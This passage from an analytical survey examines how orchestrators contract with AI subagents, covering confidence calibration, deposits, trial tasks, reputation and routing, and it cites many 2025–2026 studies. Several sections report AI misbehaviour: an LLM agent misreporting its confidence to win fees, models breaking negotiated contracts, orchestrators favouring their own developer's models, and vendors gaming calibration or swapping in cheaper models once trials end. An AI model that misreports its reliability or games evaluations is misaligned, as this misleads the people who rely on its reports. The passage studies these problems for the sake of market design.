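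The models also misjudged how many tokens they would use. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted about 15,000 tokens per task and used about 36,000, and Gemini predicted 1,800 and used 56,000. If a reliable subagent in the running example underestimated its computation by the same factor as Opus, it would accept a job on an estimate of 27 cents and spend about 65.

Studies from late 2026 still find that models are overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62% chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and resolved nine (10%). It was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to resolve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that involve acting in an environment. The models at first expected near-complete success and lowered their forecasts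 as they worked, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy late in the task.

How well a model predicts its own success can also depend on whether it is comparing different tasks or attempts at the same task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small untrained model did household tasks in a text game. After its first few steps, it distinguished well between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.83. When it started several attempts at the same task, its first estimates were hardly better than chance at predicting which would succeed (0.53). A vendor that only has to decide which tasks to accept just needs the model to distinguish between tasks.

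Asking subagents how much effort a task would take may also help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's effort rating predicted success better than its stated confidence, especially on hard tasks.

### Correcting confidence before assigning tasks

If a model's errors are regular, the orchestrator can correct its estimates before using them. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built a system that does this. A planner splits a question into steps and groups them into units of work. For each unit, the system then

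1. asks every candidate model for its confidence, from 0 to 1;
2. corrects the answer using results from public benchmarks on similar tasks;
3. raises the corrected figure to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the differences between high values, and subtracts a charge for price and slowness;
4. gives the unit to the model with the highest score.

When the system can learn whether an answer was right, it can also adjust the correction as it goes.

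The correction greatly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 22 percentage points to 2 for Grok 4.1. The next table shows how this affected the final answers when the system chose between two models and gave cost almost no weight.

| Test | Better model alone | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
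| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming, parts of problems) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Without the correction, the auction did worse than the better model alone on four of the five tests, because overconfident models won tasks they then failed. The corrected auction beat that model on all five, though only barely on SciCode. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small margin there to training the correction on competitive programming, which differs from scientific code.

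The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the correction's gain of 3.3 points amounts to one extra right answer. The MMLU-Pro result is more solid because it rests on 2,000 questions, but it includes 1.2 points that the system gained by learning the correct answers as it went. Planning also contributed to the gains over the single model, including half of the 3.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro.

A correction like this doesn't make a deposit work, because the subagent decides whether to accept the terms based on its own estimate. Even if the orchestrator knows that a subagent's "0.6" really means 0.3, the subagent still expects to succeed six times in ten. The correction helps only if the orchestrator itself chooses which subagent to use or persuades the vendor that the lower figure is right.

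#### A bidder that games the correction

Zhou and colleagues assume that the models don't adjust their reported confidence to gain an advantage. This is reasonable in their system, where nobody gets paid, but a vendor that earned money from each task would look for the report that scores best. Suppose the system has learned that a vendor succeeds 60% of the time when it reports 0.9 and 30% of the time when it reports 0.6. On a task where its honest report would be 0.6, the vendor can report 0.9, and the system will estimate its chance of success at 60% instead of 30%.

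If the system adjusts to results, failures will gradually reduce that credit. The vendor could prepare for this by understating its confidence on easy tasks, so that the system learns to revise its reports upwards, and then overstating its confidence on hard ones. It could also run a strong model while the system collects data and switch to a cheaper one afterwards.

Correcting reports in an auction that already rewards honesty can make the outcome worse. In auctions that charge the winner the runner-up's score, a provider does best to report its true chance of success. If the orchestrator marks every report down, a provider can offset this by exaggerating, and honest providers lose tasks they should have won.

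*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a strategic agent that reports high or low confidence to a user, who then decides whether to pay it a fixed fee for attempting the task. The fee is due even if the agent fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it always reports honestly, and sees a result only after hiring it.

They prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user expected every report to be honest, the user would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. Once the user expects exaggeration, failures do damage the agent's reputation. How much the agent then exaggerates depends on how much it values the next fee and how easily one failure would lose it that fee.

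Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an innocent mistake. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 points in the game. Its reports were also less informative in the game, where the gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

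They calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of the gains from delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because the reports no longer contain the information the user would need. The fixed fee is partly responsible, because it rewards the agent for taking on hopeless tasks.

### Whether promised payment changes the work

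Contract theory also assumes that a larger bonus makes an agent work harder. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. They promised the model $0.50 for each correct answer in one prompt and told it in another that there was no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without, a difference well within chance. When they also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise.

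A language model can vary its effort by writing more or less before it answers. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation, but their experiment left little room for variation. They set the models with adjustable reasoning effort to high and capped every response at 2,048 tokens. Several of the tasks were also so easy that nearly every model got them right.

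In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) showed that models can change the quality of their work but don't do so in response to a reward. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and derived a consistent ranking from each model's choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In the prompt, they told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

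Other language models compared the work without seeing the promises. Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. When the researchers replaced the promise with a direct appeal to do well, the work won 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models could therefore vary the quality of their work, and the judges could detect the difference.

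*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that promising money to Mistral 7B, a small model, raised the score it gave itself before the task from 81 to 85, but its performance fell slightly and it wrote somewhat less. Threatening it with a loss of money made it write more but did not clearly improve its performance.

None of these promises involved a trade-off, because the models did not pay for their tokens and so had nothing to gain by holding back. A bonus can only increase effort if the agent would otherwise save some. A plain instruction does more to improve a model's work than offering it credits in a prompt.

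Models do respond to payoffs when the prompt gives them an explicit choice. Barkan and colleagues' contractors accepted or declined according to the odds, and Arghal and colleagues' agent exaggerated to win fees. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models playing principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought play closer to what theory predicts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that models negotiated contracts with each other and then broke them when it suited them, and therefore predicts that such agents will need real enforcement.

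Training can also make an agent respond to payment. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) trained an agent to choose between Llama models of one and three billion parameters based on the share of the reward it would receive. A principal then tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds on mathematics problems and settled on one close to the theoretical best. A vendor's software might similarly pick a cheaper or a better model depending on what the job pays.

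*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so a designer should measure how much behaviour changes when the terms change. An orchestrator could test a vendor by varying the bonus and checking whether the pass rate changes. In the running example, raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 should get reliable subagents to start working. If the pass rate stays the same, nobody in that market is adjusting effort to the bonus, and the orchestrator can save money by lowering it as long as vendors keep accepting.

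### Contracts for an agent with mistaken beliefs

An orchestrator that knows about a subagent's mistake can profit from it. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), a principal knows how an agent's actions lead to results, while the agent has a mistaken model of this. The principal looks for the contract with the lowest true cost that makes the intended action look best under the agent's model. It can save money by promising large payments for results that the agent thinks are more likely than they are, because it makes those payments only when the results occur.

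In simulations with randomly generated problems, the principal promised more to mistaken agents than to well-informed ones but paid out less, and ended up better off. The mistaken agents earned less than they had expected.

The same thing can happen with deposits. If the orchestrator sets the deposit just below 0.45, a cheap subagent that believes its p is 0.6 accepts and loses about 24 cents per task on average. The orchestrator keeps the forfeited deposits and earns about 51 cents from it, more than the 40 cents it would get from the known alternative, so it no longer has any reason to keep the overconfident subagent out. This is another argument for sending forfeited deposits to someone else. The orchestrator would then earn only about 20 cents from that subagent and would have reason to avoid it.

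Yılmaz and colleagues also show how a principal can learn what an agent believes. The principal starts with a list of possible beliefs, offers contracts, and gives more weight to the beliefs that would explain the agent's choices. It identified the right beliefs within 200 rounds when there were three decisions per round, but with only one it sometimes settled on the wrong beliefs, and even small errors could be expensive. The method requires the principal to know the agent's costs, observe its actions and know the true odds. An orchestrator that knew a subagent's true odds would have little need for screening, but it could still learn from which contracts the subagent accepts.

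### The model's estimate and its operator's

All the evidence on self-prediction comes from models' statements about themselves, but a vendor deciding whether to post a deposit can look at its records instead. If its model's true success rate is 30% and the vendor has 100 checked results from similar tasks, the rate in those results will nearly always fall between 21% and 39%, so the vendor would have no good reason to believe the true rate is 60%.

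Fradkin and Krishnan's results suggest that such records are more useful than a model's own judgement. They gave each model a summary of its results on the other tasks, including its pass rate and how far off its earlier estimates had been. The average estimate across the six models moved from 73% to 81%, close to the true rate of 79%. But overall, the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than predicting the average pass rate for every task. The summary also did little to improve results in the simulated auctions, where profits depended on knowing which tasks a model could solve.

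A vendor can also use records to rescale a model's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling cut the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and its results from 42 points to 1. But rescaling doesn't change the order in which the estimates rank the tasks, and this model's ranking was only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. A vendor with good records should therefore know its average reliability, which is what the deposit in the running example requires, but may still be unable to tell which jobs to turn down.

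The records have to come from similar work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of one set of real software bugs and 27% of a harder set, so a vendor judging itself by the first set would badly overrate itself on the second. A vendor may also never learn how its past jobs turned out if customers don't report back. An orchestrator can reduce both problems by describing the task precisely and publishing sample tasks with their checks, so that vendors can measure their own pass rates before they put up any money.

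A new vendor has no records, and an agent that accepts jobs on its own may not check the ones it has. In those cases, the decision to post the deposit depends on the model's estimate of its own reliability. The agent's operator can guard against relying on that estimate by setting a rule in advance, such as accepting deposit contracts only for kinds of work where the logged pass rate is high enough to cover the expected losses.

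## Trial tasks and track records

The contracts described so far are for an orchestrator with no past record to consult. A vendor can learn from its logs how reliable its subagent is, and an orchestrator can build a log of its own. An orchestrator with many similar tasks can give an unknown subagent a few of them, count the passes, and then decide whether to keep using it.

Trial tasks are often cheaper with AI than with people. An employer spends weeks on a new employee's probation and learns about one person. A model can attempt hundreds of tasks in parallel, and each copy's results are evidence about every other copy. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 current models on 294 questions with known answers. The 4,116 answers cost about $50, or little more than a cent each. When Lee repeated the run with identical settings, 5.37% of the results changed from right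 to wrong or from wrong to right. A single trial is therefore weak evidence even of how a model will answer the same question again, but running more trials costs little.

### Three trial tasks

Take the running example with the known alternative, which earns the orchestrator 0.4 per task. The orchestrator gives the unknown subagent three trial tasks at a bonus of 0.3 and keeps it if it passes at least two. The chances of getting through are

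Reliable: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Cheap: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

The chance that a subagent which got through is reliable rises from 0.4 to

0.4 × 0.972 / (0.4 × 0.972 + 0.6 × 0.216) = 0.75.

Such a subagent earns the orchestrator an average of 0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.525 per task. About 52% of unknown subagents pass, and the orchestrator replaces the rest with the alternative, so its expected profit per later task is about 0.465.

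If the trials are real tasks, each earns 0.378 instead of 0.4, so the orchestrator loses 0.066 in total over the three trials. Two later tasks are enough to recover that. If the trials are practice tasks whose results are worth nothing, the orchestrator pays about 0.49 in bonuses and needs eight later tasks to recover it.

The next table shows what longer trials achieve, using the best pass mark for each length and assuming that the trials are real tasks.

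| Trials | Passes required | Reliable type gets through | Cheap type gets through | Chance of being reliable after getting through | Profit per later task | Cost of the trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 0.67 | 0.449 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 0.75 | 0.465 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 4 | 91.9% | 3.1% | 0.95 | 0.481 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 7 | 98.7% | 1.1% | 0.98 | 0.490 | 0.220 |

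Ten trials bring the orchestrator close to the full-information profit of 0.492 without a deposit. Bonuses alone never got it above 0.4.

The orchestrator can keep learning after the trials, since it has to check each result before paying anyway. Each pass triples the odds that the subagent is reliable (0.9/0.3), and each failure divides them by seven (0.7/0.1). A subagent that passed all three trials has a 95% chance of being reliable. One later failure lowers that chance to 72%, and a second in a row lowers it to 27%. The alternative is the better choice below about 45%, so the orchestrator should return to it after the second failure.

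An orchestrator can learn a lot from three trials here because the two types are so different. In Lee's comparisons, by contrast, the top two models never differed by more than 2.72 percentage points. An orchestrator would need about 1,800 tasks per model to tell a 90% success rate from an 87% one with the usual statistical confidence, but choosing the worse one would cost it only about 2 cents per one-dollar task.

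### Vendors that change models after the trials

A vendor that knows it is on trial can use a better model until the trial ends. Suppose a cheap vendor can rent the reliable model for 0.27 per task. It then breaks even on each of the three trials instead of earning 0.06, so it gives up 0.18. But its chance of passing rises from 21.6% to 97.2%, which is worth about 0.045 for each later task. Switching models is therefore profitable if at least four tasks follow the trials. If every cheap vendor did this, the trials would not help distinguish cheap vendors from reliable ones.

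*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could do this without a visible trial period. The provider can recognise likely test questions, answer those with the model it advertises, and use a cheaper model for everything else. It can also send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, which makes the change harder to detect statistically. Some substitutions are nearly impossible to detect from the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

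Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that claim to resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Of 24 model offerings tested from three of these services, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and a service that passes may still change models later. Unidentified individuals run most of the 17 resellers in the study, so the failure rate is weak evidence about established vendors. An open market for subagents would probably attract both established vendors and anonymous sellers.

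Buyers can cheaply check whether the model behind a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. The test can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. It was tested on 131 services from 34 providers.

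These tests detect that a model has changed, which is a reason to rerun the trials, but they don't show whether the new model is worse. They also suit bare models better than subagents, because a subagent that searches the web will give different answers from one day to the next even if its model stays the same. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which model is running, but the vendor has to agree to use it.

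The orchestrator can make its trials harder to recognise by using real tasks, which is also cheaper. It can also remove the vendor's reason to switch to a worse model after the trials. A vendor with access to both models prefers the reliable one once the bonus is above (0.27 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4, according to the formula Saig and colleagues derived for firms that might secretly use a cheaper model. A vendor that rented a good model for the trials then earns the most by continuing to rent it. With a bonus just above 0.4, the orchestrator earns about 0.54 per task, which is less than the 0.63 it would get from a reliable vendor that could not switch, but more than the 0.4 it would get from the alternative.

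### Records that stop applying

A record from one kind of task may not carry over to another. The best single model in Lee's comparison answered 245 of the 294 questions correctly in both runs. For 29 of the remaining questions, at least one other model was right both times. Assigning one model in advance to each of seven kinds of task, such as coding or arithmetic, recovered 21 of those 29. A cheaper fixed assignment answered 262 questions correctly at $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Lee chose and tested the assignments on the same questions.

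An orchestrator should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of task, but this leaves it with less evidence about each kind. In the running example, three trials are worthwhile only if there are at least five similar tasks in total. With 30 tasks divided evenly among seven kinds, the orchestrator would have about four of each, enough to justify one trial per kind but not three. A subagent that passes a single trial has only a 67% chance of being reliable.

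Records also go out of date. A provider may update a model, often without notice, to make it safer or cheaper to run. A subagent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on altered instructions because of rogue employees or faulty updates. If an orchestrator weights old and new results equally, a long good record can hide such a change for many tasks.

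### Finding the right bonus by trial and error

So far, the orchestrator has known which types exist and what bonus each needs. If it doesn't, it can also experiment with the contract. Computer scientists measure the profit lost while learning by regret, the profit the best fixed contract would have earned minus the profit the orchestrator actually earned.

Dütting and colleagues report bounds for a principal that meets a new agent of random type in each of S rounds. For linear contracts, which include a simple bonus for success, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to S^(2/3), apart from minor factors. For contracts that set a separate payment for each of m possible results, it grows at least as fast as S^(1 − 1/(m+2)). Ignoring constant factors, regret over a million one-dollar tasks is about one cent per task for a linear contract and at least 32 cents per task for a contract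 with ten results. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) draws the same lesson, that finer grades allow more precise incentives but can make a good contract much more expensive to find.

A principal can learn more easily when less is hidden. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) assumes that an agent can only work or shirk and that only its cost is unknown. Regret then grows in proportion to S^(2/3), however many possible results a task has and even if agents arrive in the worst possible order. With one agent whose cost never changes, regret grows at about the square root of S, or roughly 3 cents per task over a thousand tasks. The principal raises or lowers its offer depending on whether the results suggest that the agent is working. After narrowing down the agent's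 critical value this way, it settles on a contract with a small safety margin.

This assumes that the subagent responds to each offer as if there were no later ones. A subagent with low costs has a reason to hide them if it expects more work. If it idles when the orchestrator tests a bonus of 0.2, it gives up 3 cents. But if the orchestrator then concludes that the subagent works only for a bonus of 0.3, the subagent gains 6 cents on every later task.

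### A simulated labour market

When many orchestrators hire from the same pool of subagents, they can share records. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, define an agent's reputation as what the market believes about its type, given its history. They expect hidden quality to matter most when an agent is new, because few people have used it and benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work.

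Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated market called AI-Work to study this. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training. It has a hidden skill level for each kind of job, which nobody observes, including the agent itself. It also has a public reputation for each kind. In the standard version, the platform ranks bids by

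reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / price)^0.4,

adds some random noise, and matches agents to jobs. An agent's skill then determines the quality of its work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and perfection.

After each job with quality y, the platform updates two running totals, r for good work and s for bad:

r becomes λ × r + y, and s becomes λ × s + (1 − y).

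The agent's reputation is (r + W × a) / (r + s + W), where a is the average for that kind of job and W sets how much that average counts. The factor λ reduces the weight of older results. At λ = 0.85, one of the values Chiu and colleagues used, a result loses half its weight after about four more jobs, so an agent that switched to a weaker model could not rely on its old record for long.

Hidden effort matters only through training, which an agent can neglect, because it can't slack on a job it has won. The standard flat fee is the same for good and bad work. When Chiu and colleagues multiplied the fee by the quality of the work, average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across a range of settings. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

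The platform's ranking formula shows how reputation and payment by results can work together. If our two types have accurate reputations of 0.9 and 0.3, the cheap type has to ask for less than about 19% of a reliable rival's price to outrank it. Under a flat fee it can afford to, because its costs are only 11% of the rival's. If payment depends on success, the cheap type needs at least 0.1 per success and the reliable type needs 0.3, so the cheap type can't go below 33% of the rival's lowest price and loses the job. The cheap type always won when subagents competed on the bonus alone. Here the reliable type wins because the platform has evidence of its success rate instead of having to infer it from the bid.

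In the main experiment, eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5, which came second. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average reputation but only 10.9% of the market. In another experiment, all the agents ran on GPT-5, and some had a prompt telling them to assess their own position, study their rivals and plan ahead. Those agents had slightly lower reputations than agents with a standard reasoning prompt, but took 14.3% of the market against 9.7%. Success in this market therefore depended heavily on bidding skill. Revealing past winning prices increased price competition and, late in the simulation, lowered winning bids from 71% to 61% of the budget.

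Reputation can be useful even when checking is free and perfect, although Chiu and colleagues suggest that such checking would make it unnecessary. In the running example, the check is free and never wrong, yet the orchestrator still gains about 6.5 cents per later task from three trials. The orchestrator can use the check to decide whether to pay for a result, but it needs a record to decide whom to hire next.

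#### Newcomers

A good agent with no record may never get the chance to build one. In AI-Work, agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the jobs when they could do many at once, as software can. The work was spread more evenly when there were more kinds of job. The Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, fell from 0.70 with one kind to 0.24 with 64.

In the running example, an orchestrator with only one task always uses the known alternative, because it has no later tasks on which to recover the cost of a trial. If every orchestrator has only one task, nobody tries the newcomer, even though together they would gain from knowing whether it is reliable. The newcomer could pay for its own trial by accepting a lower bonus. If the bonus were about 0.26, the orchestrator would earn as much from the trial as from the alternative. A reliable newcomer would then lose almost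 4 cents per trial, which it could recover only if later work paid a bonus above its break-even level of 0.3.

A shared record also gives bad agents a reason to register again under a new name. AI-Work's formula gives a newcomer the average reputation for its kind of job, so any agent below that average would gain by doing this. A marketplace can rate newcomers lower to prevent it, but that makes it harder for good newcomers to get started.

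### How orchestrators and routers choose

Current orchestrators make poor use of information about other models. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) let 11 models act as orchestrators that could pass parts of a job to one another. It first measured each model's pass rate on seven skills, then counted how often an orchestrator picked the best model for the skill it needed.

| What the orchestrator had | Delegations | Picked the best model |
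| --- | --- | --- |
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on developers' claims and public leaderboards | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries written by two other language models | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates and costs | 250 | 20.8% |
| The same measurements, but only when it looked them up | 122 | 29.5% |

A random choice would be right about 10% of the time. Orchestrators chose less accurately with developers' claims or leaderboard results than with names alone. They chose most accurately with measurements, especially when they had to look them up instead of finding them in their instructions. Some orchestrators also favoured models from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though in only 52 delegations.

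Better choices did not improve the final results, partly because the orchestrators rarely delegated. Even on the test where they delegated most, they averaged less than once for every two tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, but this optimistically assumes that the best model could take over the whole task. Some measurements also relied on few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82% on following a company's policies by passing 9 of 11 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

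Names can also lead orchestrators to overspend. In a pilot study for *ToolOrchestra* (2025), the small model Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5 despite instructions to keep costs as low as possible. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's name with an anonymous label that showed only its rank in ability and cost, then trained the orchestrator on the results of its choices. During training, the share of work it gave to the weaker, cheaper model rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. Adding a third model after training improved the orchestrator's performance further.

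Routers, which choose a model for each question, learn from much larger records. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on five sets of questions. The five best routers differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the simplest methods, which looks up how each model did on similar past questions, was among the top two on every set. But even the best configurations scored 11 to 29 points below a perfect router, which would always pick a model that answers correctly if there is one. The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average, and did badly on questions that only a few models could answer. Ten times as much training data, combined with larger and better-trained networks for reading the questions, added only 1.24 points.

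*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 sets of questions, likewise found that several routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
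| Perfect router | 91.6 |

The best router did slightly worse than a table that assigned one model to each set of questions. Records therefore seem to help an orchestrator choose a subagent for a kind of task, but they don't reveal much about which subagent will succeed at a particular task. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of each model's attempt before choosing. An orchestrator would then have to pay several subagents to start the same task.
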